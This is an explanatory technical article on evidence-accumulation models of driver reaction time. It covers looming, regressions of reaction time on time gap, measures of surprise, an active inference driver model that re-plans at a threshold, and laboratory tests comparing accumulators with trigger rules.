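# Evidence Accumulation and Re-planning Thresholds in Models of Driver Reaction Time

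## Why a driver's reaction time is not a fixed number

Driver reaction time is the time between the first sign of a conflict on the road and the driver's first braking or steering in response. Much of the literature calls it "response time", or "brake reaction time" where only braking counts. Road engineers use it to work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see, crash investigators use it to judge whether an attentive driver could have stopped, and developers of automated vehicles compare their own systems with it. Much of the older research looked for typical values, such as one and a half seconds for a surprise. Newer models instead describe a process in which evidence that something is wrong adds up over time, and the driver acts when the total reaches a threshold. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues,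 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) presents the fullest of these models, which simulates a driver who follows the current plan until the total reaches the threshold and only then works out a new one.

### What the driver sees

Two cars travel along a straight road, one behind the other, at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and 30 metres apart. The time gap, which is the time the following car would need to cover that distance at its present speed, is 1.5 seconds. Time-to-collision, the time until contact if both vehicles keep their present speed and course, has no finite value while the speeds match. Then the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. After one second it is 5 metres per second slower than the following car, the distance has shrunk to 27.5 metres, and time-to-collision is 5.5 seconds. After another second, time-to-collision is 2 seconds.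 If the following driver does nothing, the cars touch about three and a half seconds after the braking began.

The driver cannot read off any of these distances or speeds. What reaches the eye is an image of the car ahead, and the angle that the image takes up follows from geometry:

θ = 2 arctan(W / 2d)

Here W is the width of the car and d the distance to it. Looming is the rate at which this angle grows, in radians per second. For a closing speed c it comes to

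looming = W c / (d² + W²/4)

When a driver closes at 10 metres per second on a car 1.8 metres wide, the car takes up 0.030 radians of the driver's view at a distance of 60 metres, and looming, the rate at which that angle grows, is 0.005 radians per second. At 20 metres the car takes up 0.090 radians and looming is 0.045 radians per second. Looming rises ninefold as the distance falls to a third, so a closing car seems to change little for a while and then swell suddenly. Drivers don't notice very slow growth, and Schumann and colleagues build such a limit into their simulated driver.

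The ratio of looming to visual angle, known as inverse tau, is about 0.17 per second at 60 metres and 0.5 per second at 20 metres. Its reciprocal is the time-to-collision, which is 6 seconds at the first distance and 2 seconds at the second. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) used inverse tau in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* to measure how urgent a situation was, since drivers can perceive it without knowing distance or speed.

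### Typical values and the objection to them

In the older account, a driver detects an object, identifies it, decides what to do and starts to move a foot or a hand, and the reaction time is the sum of the times these steps take. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for people who work on road safety in the United States, still describes these four stages, with timing that typically starts when the object enters the driver's field of view.

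If each stage takes about as long every time, the total reaction time should be roughly constant for a given kind of event. Green's much-cited 2000 review gave one value for each degree of expectation: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when the driver knows the event is coming, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object suddenly entering the driver's path.

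Summala objected in the same year that such values leave out urgency. According to Markkula and colleagues, Summala pointed to evidence that drivers react within a second even to highly unexpected events when the situation is urgent enough. The objection applies to more than the 1.5-second figure because, as Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, a value tied to the driver's mental stages must be the same whether the car behind follows closely or at a distance.

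For some purposes, variation in reaction time hardly matters. A highway designer has to provide enough visible road for a driver to react and then brake to a stop. According to *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which pools four braking studies, drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to react to an unexpected object, and 95 per cent took no more than 2.0 seconds. US design practice allows 2.5 seconds. A constant that exceeds nearly every driver's reaction time is enough for the designer, but it cannot predict when a particular driver would have braked in a particular situation.

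Studies of drivers behind a braking car show how much the situation counts. Engström first combined such studies in 2010, and Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, give the full account. There were six studies, five in simulators and one on the road, with ten conditions to compare. In one simulator study the car ahead braked gently, at 2.1 metres per second squared, with the time gap set at 1.8 seconds; in the road study the drivers had instructions to keep 40 metres behind at 95 kilometres per hour. Average reaction times ran from about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A straight line through the averages accounts for 88 per cent of their variance, with nothing but the time gap at the moment of braking as input:

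reaction time = 0.286 s + 0.445 × time gap

A driver one second behind should thus react after about 0.73 seconds, and a driver two seconds behind after about 1.18.

The 88 per cent refers to differences between the averages of study conditions and doesn't measure how much individual drivers differ within one condition. The line is based on only ten points, and Engström had to estimate some of the time gaps because the original papers often left out speeds or braking rates. Still, it held up reasonably well on two simulator experiments from outside the set. For time gaps of about 1.3 and 2.0 seconds, the line predicts reaction times of 0.86 and 1.18 seconds, and the drivers in those experiments averaged 0.80 and 1.06. In two of the six studies, older drivers braked later than younger ones, but they also kept longer gaps, which may explain some of the apparent slowing with age.

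Half of the data came from drivers who were also doing a mental task, such as talking on the phone or rehearsing a list of digits. Their line is about twice as steep, at 0.882 seconds of reaction time for each second of time gap. The extra task adds almost nothing to reaction time at a one-second gap, but nearly half a second at a two-second gap. Engström and colleagues suggest that undistracted participants watch for the brake lights because they know the car ahead will brake sooner or later, while distracted drivers have to wait for looming, which takes longer to appear when the gap is long. Hardly anyone in real traffic is waiting for the brake lights, so if this explanation is right, the experiments understate how much reaction time depends on the time gap in an actual emergency.

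### When to start the clock

In these experiments, researchers measure reaction time from a moment they control, when the car ahead begins to brake. On the open road there is often no such moment. Engström and colleagues (2022) describe a car on a side road that approaches a junction at constant speed and, instead of yielding, drives out in front of someone on the main road. The driver on the main road could see the other car long before anything was wrong. The danger arose because that car failed to slow down, so no change in its movement marked when the danger began.

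When a queue forms at a red signal, the brake lights of the car ahead are a clear event to time from, but the driver behind expected the car to brake and may already be slowing, so the time counted from the lights is a poor measure of reaction time. On a long descent, the lights may have been on for some time before the car ahead brakes firmly.

A measured reaction time can change a good deal depending on when the researcher starts counting. If the following driver in the two-car example brakes 2 seconds after the brake lights come on, the reaction time counted from the lights is 2 seconds. Looming passes 0.01 radians per second about 0.9 seconds after the lights, so the reaction time counted from that point is about 1.1 seconds. Markkula and colleagues similarly argue that it is inaccurate to describe emergency braking as a slow reaction to one hazard onset picked by a researcher. A reaction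 that looks slow may be a fairly quick response to looming that built up late.

Some experimenters avoid the problem of when to start the clock by controlling when the decision can begin. In *Knowing When to Move*, a review of accumulation models in traffic, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) mention one study in which the oncoming car appeared at the instant the driver stopped at the line, and another in which something blocked the view of the junction until the decision could begin. For real conflicts, Engström and colleagues start the clock at the first observation that contradicts what the driver expected. For the car on the side road, that is the point at which it can no longer brake comfortably to a stop. The proposal makes sense of both junctions, but it requires someone to judge what the driver expected, in practice by watching video and applying written rules. It also ties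 reaction time to experience, because drivers from two countries with different traffic habits could have different first signs of a conflict in the same manoeuvre.

### Adding evidence up to a threshold

Evidence accumulation models come from laboratory psychology, where they describe quick judgements about simple stimuli. Bontje and colleagues found 28 publications since 2014 that apply them to traffic. The models start from a signal, a quantity that changes as the situation unfolds and counts in favour of acting. For braking, the signal is usually looming. For a pedestrian at the kerb, it is mostly the time until an approaching vehicle arrives. In the model of Schumann and colleagues, it is surprise, a measure of how far events depart from what the driver expects or prefers. The accumulation rate scales the signal's contribution to a running total, D, and the driver acts when D reaches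 the threshold, a.

A model that has to explain a choice, such as crossing or waiting, uses two thresholds, one for each option. Where the only question is when a single action begins, one is enough. In a common form the total changes according to

dD = v dt + σ dW

In a short interval dt, the accumulated evidence rises by v dt, where v is the signal multiplied by the accumulation rate. It also moves up or down at random by σ dW, where dW is a random draw with an average of zero and a variance of dt, and σ sets the size of the noise. Because of this noise, the same driver's reaction time varies even when the situation is the same.

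If the threshold is 1 and there is no noise, the total reaches it in half a second when v is 2 per second and in one second when v is 1 per second. Adding noise with σ = 0.3 doesn't change either average, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 seconds when v is 2 and 0.3 seconds when v is 1, because noise has more time to affect the total when it climbs slowly. In 2018, Engström and colleagues made the corresponding prediction for drivers, that reaction times should vary more at longer time gaps. The studies behind their line reported too little about this variation to test the prediction.

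Two further parts complete the usual model. Non-decision time covers what happens outside the adding-up, mainly the processing of the image and the movement of the foot. If it is 0.3 seconds, the average reaction times in the example become 0.8 and 1.3 seconds. A leak, which at least seven of the 28 publications include, lets earlier evidence fade. The total then loses a fixed share of itself per unit of time:

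dD = (v − kD) dt + σ dW

With k at 1 per second, a signal that gives v = 2 reaches the threshold after 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5. A signal that gives v = 0.8 can never lift the total above 0.8, so the driver does not react unless noise pushes the total over the threshold. A faint signal can therefore persist indefinitely without a reaction, whereas in a model without a leak it would eventually trigger one.

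Accumulation alone does not explain why reaction time depends on the time gap. Engström and colleagues make this point about an earlier model in which evidence starts to accumulate when the car ahead brakes, at a rate that does not depend on the situation. Such a model reproduces the scatter of reaction times within one experiment, but it gives the same average at every time gap. It can reproduce the effect of the gap only if the accumulation rate v follows a signal that grows faster when the cars are close.

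We can compare three rules using the two cars from the beginning, at time gaps of 1.5 seconds (30 metres) and 3 seconds (60 metres). Under the first rule, the driver brakes after a fixed delay of 1.25 seconds from the brake lights, Green's value for that event. Under the second, a trigger on the momentary signal, the driver brakes as soon as looming reaches 0.02 radians per second. The third is an accumulator without noise or leak, with a threshold of 1 and an accumulation rate of 100, so that v is 100 times the looming. These settings are illustrative, and non-decision time is zero.

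| Rule | Reaction time, 1.5 s gap | Looming at reaction (rad/s) | Reaction time, 3 s gap | Looming at reaction (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 1.25 s | 0.017 | 1.25 s | 0.004 |
| Trigger on momentary looming | 1.4 s | 0.020 | 3.0 s | 0.020 |
| Accumulated looming | 1.3 s | 0.018 | 2.4 s | 0.011 |

Only the fixed delay gives the same reaction time at every gap. The other two rules, a momentary trigger and accumulation, both give longer reaction times at longer gaps, so the regression line from the braking studies cannot distinguish them. A momentary trigger implies that drivers react at the same looming value in every situation, whereas accumulation implies a lower value where looming grows slowly, because a weak signal over a long time adds up to the same total as a strong one over a short time. Experts in crash litigation commonly assume a momentary trigger when they argue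 about whether an attentive driver could have avoided a collision. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to test the two rules against each other in the laboratory.

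## How the model decides when to re-plan

Looming is the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows, so adding it up over time gives the image's total growth. Without noise or leak, the accumulator from the two-car example (accumulation rate 100, threshold 1) makes the driver brake once the image has grown by 0.01 radians. This rule ignores what the driver expected to see, even though a driver who closes in on purpose sees the same looming as one who is about to crash.

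### From looming to surprise

Markkula proposed an accumulator model of drivers' braking in 2014, and later models have changed the quantity it accumulates. Engström and colleagues (2022) show why with the example of a car that slows down to leave the road. The driver behind lets the gap shrink, expecting the other car to leave the lane before they meet. The conflict begins when the turning car unexpectedly stops. With a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the looming accumulator makes the driver brake after 0.6 seconds, whether or not the turning car stops.

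One remedy is to accumulate only the difference between the looming the driver observes and the looming the driver predicted. At 20 metres, a driver who expects to close at 5 metres per second expects looming of about 0.022 radians per second. If the closing speed is 10 metres per second because the turning car has stopped, the observed looming is 0.045, and the model accumulates only the excess. Svärd and colleagues built such a model in 2017, and Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues applied the idea in 2020 to drivers whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, had failed without warning. Because these models predict only looming, they apply only to conflicts with a car in front. When a car in the next lane cuts in, the first sign is its sideways position, which these models don't predict.

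Engström and colleagues therefore accumulate surprise. The driver starts with a prior belief, a probability distribution over what the other road user will do, and an observation is surprising if it was improbable under that belief. With D as the running total, s(t) as the surprise, λ as the accumulation rate and k as the leak, their model reads

dD/dt = λ s(t) − k D + noise

and the driver starts an evasive manoeuvre when D reaches 1. (In the 2022 paper the letters have other meanings: λ stands for the leak and k for the accumulation rate.) The turning car now causes no reaction as long as it does what the driver expects, and evidence starts to build when it stops.

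Engström and colleagues demonstrated the equation on one simulated cut-in. The prior belief came from MultiPath, a model trained on large amounts of driving data to predict where vehicles will go. At each moment they compared the other car's sideways position with the prediction made one second earlier. Surprise stayed near zero until the car began to move across, then rose, and the total reached the threshold. The only version they tested against recorded crashes was a simpler one, in which people annotate the evidence by hand.

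### Putting a number on surprise

For an accumulator, the formula for surprise matters a good deal, because small errors add up. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, compared several candidates. The best known is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability. Residual information, which they introduced, measures how much less probable the observation was than the most probable one:

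residual information = log(highest probability / probability of what happened)

A driver might give the car ahead a 70 per cent chance of holding its speed, a 25 per cent chance of slowing gently and a 5 per cent chance of braking hard. With natural logarithms, the two measures come to:

| What the car ahead does | Probability | Surprisal | Residual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 |
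| Slows gently | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Brakes hard | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.64 |

Surprisal is above zero even when the most expected thing happens, although Macedo and colleagues found in 2004 that people report no surprise in that case. An accumulator that added up surprisal without a leak would eventually reach its threshold on an empty road. For a continuous quantity such as position, surprisal also depends on an arbitrary choice of bin width. Halving the width halves every probability and adds 0.69 to every surprisal. The bin width cancels out in residual information. For a normal distribution, residual information equals half the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations, so an observation two standard deviations from the mean scores 2 and one at three scores 4.5.

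Bayesian surprise compares two beliefs about the same future moment, one from before the new observation and one from after it:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P′(x) log(P′(x) / P(x))

where P is the earlier belief, P′ the later one, and the sum runs over all outcomes x. It can pick up an event early, because hard braking changes where the car will be in a few seconds before it has much effect on where the car is now. But it also rises when the driver learns something unremarkable. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with its turn signal on, whose driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal. If the two are equally likely, finding out which is true scores 0.69, though neither would startle anyone. Their second new measure, antithesis, counts only outcomes that were improbable before and have become more probable.

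They applied the four measures to two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped in the middle of a right turn. Surprisal clearly failed to return to zero in the second event, and antithesis was at zero more often than Bayesian surprise. Two events illustrate how the measures behave, but they can't establish which one best matches drivers' surprise.

None of the four measures accounts for whether a surprising event matters to the driver. A vehicle stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road or a pedestrian running across a path in a park beside a highway would surprise anyone who saw it, but neither calls for braking. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues noted that a model of reaction time would need some filter for relevance and left its design for later work.

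### Evidence against the current plan

Schumann and colleagues avoid the problem of relevance by measuring how badly the driver's current plan now fits what the driver wants. They take the idea from active inference, a theory in which agents perceive and act so as to keep their observations expected and preferred. Just as a fish, in their example, expects and prefers to be in water, a driver expects and prefers to make progress in the proper lane without hitting anything. These preferences form a probability distribution, p(o), over observations. Undesired observations are improbable by definition, so the logarithm of an observation's probability can measure how unwelcome it is.

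The distribution is a product of separate preferences, so their logarithms add. The table shows how far some departures from these preferences lower the score below its maximum in each 0.2-second step. The reductions for speed, braking and steering follow from the standard deviations in the article and the rule for normal distributions above.

| Preference | Example of a departure | Cost per step |
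|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial speed (standard deviation 0.5 m/s) | 5 m/s too slow | 50 |
| Avoid accelerating and braking (0.1 m/s²) | Braking at 5 m/s² | 1,250 |
| Avoid steering (0.02 rad/s) | Steering at 0.1 rad/s | 12.5 |
| Stay in lane | On the line or in the opposing lane | 1,000 |
| Stay on the road | Off the road | 15,000 |
| Avoid collisions | After a collision at 10 m/s | 10,000 |

Another preference, for safety margins, penalises positions from which the driver could not avoid a crash if the other car braked suddenly and the driver reacted after one second.

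The pragmatic value of a plan at a future step is the average of ln p(o) over the futures that the simulated driver considers possible. A plan covers H = 30 steps, or 6 seconds. To compare plans, the model computes their expected free energy, G, for which lower is better:

G = − Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

The sum runs over the 30 steps. Epistemic value is higher for plans that are expected to produce varied and reliable observations, and so reduce the driver's uncertainty. A driver who edges forward to see past a parked van gives up a little pragmatic value to gain epistemic value. In a sudden conflict, there is seldom much epistemic value to gain, so the choice of plan depends mostly on pragmatic value.

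The decision to re-plan depends on pragmatic value alone. At each step t, the model computes the surprise ε and adds it to the total E:

ε_t = H × max ln p(o) − Σ pragmatic value of the current plan

E_t = E_(t−1) + λ ε_t

The first term of ε is the score of a perfect plan, one that would bring the most preferred observation at all 30 steps. ε is therefore the current plan's residual information, which is zero for a perfect plan and never negative. When the accumulated evidence E reaches 1, the simulated driver discards the plan and makes a new one. The accumulation rate λ is only 10^−5.95 (about 0.0000011) because ε can reach hundreds of thousands.

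An unexpected stop on a parallel road does not affect ε, because the current plan is as good as it was before. But "surprise" now has a broader meaning than in the 2022 model. A driver stuck behind a slow tractor accumulates evidence against the plan even if the tractor behaves exactly as expected, because the driver would prefer to go faster. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues had pointed out that active inference allows this broader meaning, in which slower progress than expected is surprising.

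### One step of 0.2 seconds

At each step, the simulated driver perceives the visual angle of the car ahead and its looming, and infers distance and speed from them. The error in the perceived angle is the same at every distance, but the angle changes less per metre when the car is far away, so an error equivalent to 10 centimetres at 20 metres is equivalent to 90 centimetres at 60 metres.

The simulated driver does not detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second and takes the car ahead to be keeping pace. For a car 1.72 metres wide, as in the simulations, the closing speed must exceed about 1.1 metres per second at 30 metres and 4.5 at 60 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the closing speed reaches these values after about 0.2 seconds at the shorter distance and 0.85 at the longer one. Part of the longer reaction time at long gaps therefore passes before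 any evidence has accumulated. The model has no comparable limit for sideways movement, so the simulated driver immediately detects an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line.

The model represents the driver's belief about the other car with 75 particles. Each particle is a complete guess about that car, including its position, speed and heading. The model moves every particle forward one time step with random changes in acceleration and steering, combines the result with the new observation by Bayes' rule, and draws 75 new particles from the combined distribution. In the 2024 model of routine driving that Schumann and colleagues built on, the update could only favour some existing particles over others. Their version can also place particles outside the old range, so the belief can jump when the other car brakes harder than any existing particle predicted.

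The particles then run forward 6 seconds to predict what the other car will do. If mechanics alone governed this prediction, some particles of every oncoming car would swerve across the centre line, and the simulated driver would keep taking evasive action in ordinary traffic. The model therefore favours futures in which the other car follows the rules. Let n be a number that is high when a car complies with the rules of the road and low when it does not. A predicted state gets the weight

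min { n now, harmonic mean of n one step later and n four seconds later }

The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab/(a + b), and it stays close to the smaller one. The supplement to the 2025 preprint of *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues) sets n to 1 for a car in its own lane and 0.02 for a car in the wrong lane. An oncoming car that stays in its lane therefore has a weight of 1. A car that is still in its lane but will enter the wrong one within four seconds on its current course has a weight of 0.04, and few particles take that course.

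Once the other car is in the wrong lane, the current value of n is 0.02, which caps the weight at 0.02 whether the car carries on or turns back. The rules then no longer favour either course, so the simulated driver judges how likely each is from mechanics alone.

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same model, simulates a junction where another car should give way but keeps its speed. About three seconds in, the other car would have to brake harder and harder to stop, and the simulated driver begins to doubt that it will yield. The driver starts to brake two seconds later, because the model updates its prediction as soon as the evidence changes but re-plans only when the threshold is reached.

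Schumann and colleagues programmed the relevant rules, such as keeping in lane or giving way, separately for each scenario. The other car in their simulations never reacts to the driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues extend the model to two interacting drivers in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*.

The current plan is a list of 30 accelerations and steering rates. The model drops the first action, which the driver has just carried out, and searches for one new action to add at the end. This is a plan extension. The model also computes ε for the plan and updates the total. As long as the total is below 1, the driver carries out the next action on the list.

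At every step, the simulated driver perceives the braking car, predicts the collision and evaluates how bad its plan has become, often well before it reacts. The threshold delays only the search for a complete new plan. Extending the existing plan cannot prevent a collision 2 seconds away, because it only adds an action 6 seconds ahead.

### From the total to a reaction time

We can estimate the timing from the collision cost alone. Suppose all 75 particles predict a collision in 2 seconds at an impact speed of 10 metres per second. The remaining 20 steps of the plan lie after contact, and the model applies the collision cost to each of them. The surprise is then 20 × 10,000 = 200,000, which at the model's accumulation rate adds about 0.22 to the total at each step. The total reaches 1.12 on the fifth step, passing the threshold after 1.0 second. If only a quarter of the particles predict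 the collision, the total grows by 0.056 per step and needs 18 steps, or 3.6 seconds, to pass the threshold.

The calculation assumes constant evidence, but evidence changes during a real conflict. If contact were 2 seconds away, a driver who needed 3.6 seconds to re-plan would crash first. In a simulated conflict, more particles usually predict the collision as the cars get closer, and more of the plan's 30 steps fall after it, so the accumulated evidence grows faster and faster. Still, the calculation shows how uncertainty slows the reaction. Surprise is averaged over particles, so each particle in which the other car turns away lowers it.

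The severity of the collision also matters. According to the supplement, the cost per step after contact is

10,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × impact speed / 10)

with the speed in metres per second. For two cars that meet head-on at 17.9 metres per second each, it comes to about 30,600. If all particles predict contact in 2 seconds, the total then grows by 0.69 per step and passes the threshold on the second step, after 0.4 seconds. The model thus implies that drivers abandon a plan sooner when the predicted crash is worse, even if the time left and the certainty of the crash are the same. A model that accumulates only looming makes no such allowance for consequences, although a higher closing speed also raises looming.

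The results depend heavily on λ. The preprint used 10^−5.9, only 12 per cent higher than the published value. With that value, the total in the first calculation passes the threshold on the fourth step, and the reaction comes after 0.8 seconds. If λ were about four and a half times the published value, a single step would be enough to pass the threshold, and the driver would re-plan continually in such a conflict.

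Schumann and colleagues found in their sensitivity analysis that the fit to human data depended mostly on λ and the collision cost. Small changes to the collision cost made the fit much worse, while small changes to most other settings did not. The timing in the calculation above depends only on the product of λ and the collision cost, so halving one and doubling the other would not change it. But the collision cost also determines how much braking or swerving a driver will accept to avoid a crash.

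### Finding and starting the new plan

When the total reaches 1, the model searches for a new plan by the cross-entropy method. It draws 100 candidate plans at random, each with 30 accelerations and 30 steering rates, and computes the expected free energy of each plan. It keeps the ten best and draws 100 new candidates using the mean and spread of each action among those ten. After ten rounds, it adopts the best plan of the last round. A plan extension uses the same procedure but searches for only one acceleration and one steering rate.

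In the table, driving on into the collision of the first calculation has a cost of 200,000. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for 2 seconds, then staying 10 metres per second below the preferred speed for the other 4 seconds, has a cost of about 17,000. Swerving into the opposing lane for 3 seconds has a cost of about 15,000, plus a little for the steering. Any evasive manoeuvre is far better than none, but the choice between braking and swerving can depend on small differences in cost. A search of only 1,000 candidate plans can miss the best one. Schumann and colleagues intend this, because people also have a limited capacity to plan under time pressure.

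The car takes time to slow even after the model finds a good new plan. Drivers use one foot for both pedals, so the model requires 0.2 seconds with neither pedal pressed between accelerating and braking, during which the car slows only slightly. It also limits how quickly the pressure on a pedal can change. Steering doesn't require the 0.2-second gap, so a driver can start to swerve sooner after re-planning than they can start to brake.

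In one of the simulations, both cars travel at 15 metres per second with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The car ahead begins to brake, and the simulated driver's belief updates to reflect this 0.6 seconds later. The accumulated surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. The new plan is emergency braking, and the car begins to slow 0.2 seconds after that, for a reaction time of 1.4 seconds. Accumulating surprise therefore accounts for less than half of the delay, the same share as perception.

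### What happens to the total afterwards

The Methods section of the published article describes the threshold but not what happens to the accumulated total, E, after it crosses the threshold. The supplement to the preprint states that E resets to zero after a full re-plan. The published simulations must do the same, or something close to it, because their full re-plans are at least 0.4 seconds apart. Surprise is never negative, so without a reset E would stay above 1 and the driver would re-plan at every later step.

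Because of the reset, the threshold also determines how soon a driver corrects a poor decision. If the new plan removes the danger but requires some hard braking, ε falls to about 17,000 in the example above, and the accumulated evidence grows by only about 0.02 per step. If the new plan still leads to a collision, evidence builds up as fast as before, and another full re-plan follows within about a second. A driver in the model can therefore brake first and swerve later without any rule for this sequence.

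Between re-plans, the total can't fall, because the model has no leak. Suppose an oncoming car drifts towards the centre line and then corrects itself, by which time the total has reached 0.6. The total stays at 0.6 after the danger has passed. If a real conflict follows with all particles predicting a collision, as in the first calculation, the total needs only two more steps to reach the threshold instead of five, so the simulated driver reacts after 0.4 seconds instead of 1.0. The effect would be just as strong if the next conflict came minutes later, which makes it hard to defend as the alertness of a driver who has just had a scare.

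Small sources of surprise also accumulate. Driving 5 metres per second below the preferred speed adds a surprise of 30 × 50 = 1,500 per step, which reaches the threshold after about two minutes. This does little harm, since a full re-plan in calm traffic may produce much the same plan as before. But it adds a re-planning cycle unrelated to any hazard, and the point in that cycle at which a hazard appears affects how soon the driver reacts. In the leaky model of 2022, accumulated evidence from such a weak source would level off below the threshold. Schumann and colleagues mention a decay of surprise as a possible addition.

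The simulations also have no noise in the accumulation, so the same sequence of surprise always leads to a re-plan at the same step. Simulated reaction times still vary because the particles and candidate plans are drawn at random, but they vary less than those of human drivers. Schumann and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the accumulation could narrow the difference. The simulations also use one set of parameters for everyone, although real drivers differ from one another.

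Without noise, the model doesn't need a separate parameter for the threshold. In a noisy accumulator, doubling both the accumulation rate and the threshold leaves the average reaction time unchanged but halves its standard deviation, so data on the spread of reaction times can separate the two. Without noise, only their ratio matters, and Schumann and colleagues can fix the threshold at 1. Psychologists usually interpret the accumulation rate as the quality of the evidence, or how efficiently a person processes it, and the threshold as caution. This model represents both a cautious driver and a driver who processes evidence slowly with a low λ, so it can't distinguish between them.

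### Accumulation as an addition to the theory

Active inference supplies the preferences, the expected free energy and the idea that surprise should drive behaviour, but not the threshold. In the 2024 model of routine driving, which lacks an accumulator, the driver would react to a sudden hazard much faster than people do. Schumann and colleagues added the accumulator to slow the reaction.

Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that accumulation might instead arise from active inference itself, because an agent that updates its belief a little with each observation is already gathering evidence. FitzGerald and colleagues described evidence accumulation in these terms in 2015. Schumann and colleagues argue that it is hard to get realistic reaction times from a simplified model this way, and that a separate accumulator is easier to tune. Their model also departs from active inference by using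 ordinary Bayesian updating instead of minimising variational free energy.

The threshold therefore needs separate evidence. If the model times reactions well, this supports the claim that drivers accumulate something like dissatisfaction with their plan. It does little to support active inference as a theory of the mind, because a different planner with the same costs and threshold could produce similar timing. Active inference also doesn't predict how long a driver will keep to a bad plan. That depends on λ, which Schumann and colleagues set by hand, along with twelve other parameters, by comparing simulated drivers with real ones.

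## Laboratory and simulator tests of accumulation against simpler rules

To tell whether people react after a fixed delay, in response to a momentary trigger, or by accumulating evidence, researchers need many reactions from the same person to signals of known strength. The most thorough test so far used a photograph of a car on a screen.

### Noticing that a car is coming closer

In 1999, Lamble, Laakso and Summala had drivers on a test track follow a car at 20 or 40 metres and press the brake as soon as they saw it come closer. The lead car slowed at 0.7 metres per second squared and showed no brake lights. Drivers noticed the approach at a lower looming value from 40 metres than from 20, although a fixed detection level should give the same value at both distances.

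Markkula and colleagues (2021) turned the track test into a laboratory task. Participants sat a metre from a screen and kept their eyes on a red dot. The back of a car appeared behind the dot, at the size it would have from 20 or 40 metres. After 1.5 to 3.5 seconds the image began to grow, as if the car were slowing by 0.35 or 0.7 metres per second squared, and participants pressed the space bar when they saw it growing. In one trial out of six, the image did not grow. Each participant completed 50 trials for each of the four combinations of distance and deceleration. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) during the task. The main analysis covers 22 people.

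Average reaction times ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds across the four conditions, which rules out a fixed delay. Participants also noticed the car's image growing at lower looming values when the car was farther away and when it slowed more gently. A trigger fixed at the average looming value would fire too early in the fast conditions and too late in the slow ones.

In the slowest condition, with half the deceleration at twice the distance, looming builds up about eight times more slowly than in the fastest, so a momentary trigger takes eight times as long to fire. An accumulator takes only about 2.8 times as long, because its total grows with the square of the time. If non-decision time is 0.4 seconds, the measured averages leave 0.7 and 2.0 seconds for the decision, which is close to the accumulator's ratio. For a momentary trigger to produce the same averages, non-decision time would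 have to be 0.9 seconds, which is long for pressing a key.

The calculation leaves out noise. If the perceived signal fluctuates and the participant reacts as soon as it exceeds the trigger level, a slowly growing signal has more time to cross that level by chance. A noisy trigger therefore predicts reactions at lower looming values in the slow conditions, as accumulation does, so the direction of the effect cannot distinguish the two models.

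Markkula and colleagues compared a noisy trigger model with an accumulator model by fitting each to whole distributions of reaction times, separately for each participant. In the noisy trigger, the noise is new at each moment, and the chance of reacting depends only on the signal at that moment. The accumulator adds up signal and noise over time. The two models have the same number of free parameters, but their distributions differ in position and shape. Unlike the accumulator, the noisy trigger produced reactions that were much too late in the slow conditions.

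The Akaike information criterion (AIC) puts a number on such differences:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of more than 14 counts as very strong support for the model with the lower value. The accumulator had the lower AIC for all but one participant, by 43.2 on average. Letting the accumulation rate vary from trial to trial lowered the AIC by another 29.1 on average.

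A second fitting method, which simulates many data sets and keeps the parameters whose results resemble the participant's, gave weaker support. By this method, the data were three to seven times more probable under the accumulator than under the noisy trigger, and it remained unclear whether the accumulation rate had to vary.

The accumulator also reproduced an effect that Markkula and colleagues had not fitted it to. Participants were slightly more sensitive to looming when the car had stood still for longer before its image began to grow. In the model, noise moves the total during the wait, and because the total cannot drop below zero, it tends to be higher after a longer wait. This higher starting total increases sensitivity by about the observed amount.

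Neither adding a leak nor setting a minimum looming value for accumulation improved the fit. The second result is hard to reconcile with the re-planning model of Schumann and colleagues, whose simulated driver cannot see looming below 0.00215 radians per second. Looming had reached only about 0.001 radians per second at the average reaction time in the slowest condition. But the participants were watching a single car in a dark room, and a driver watching a whole road may well miss looming that they could see.

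The result on the leak holds for trials of a few seconds. Markkula and colleagues note that if looming were even slower, a total that never fades could reach the threshold through noise alone. Participants pressed the key in 6.1 per cent of the trials in which the car's image never grew.

### What the brain signal adds

In many decision tasks, an electrical potential over the back of the head, called the centroparietal positivity, rises while a person decides and peaks when they respond. With abstract stimuli, the rise lasts almost the whole reaction time, and it starts longer before the response when the evidence is weak. A running total of evidence would behave the same way, so researchers often use the signal to measure evidence accumulation in the brain.

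In the looming task, the signal showed the peak but not the long rise. Although average reaction times differed by more than a second between conditions, the signal rose for less than half a second in all of them. Its average starting time relative to the key press differed by at most 22 milliseconds between conditions. Markkula and colleagues found no version of the accumulator that matched both the key presses and the rise of the signal, so the signal was evidently not the running total of looming.

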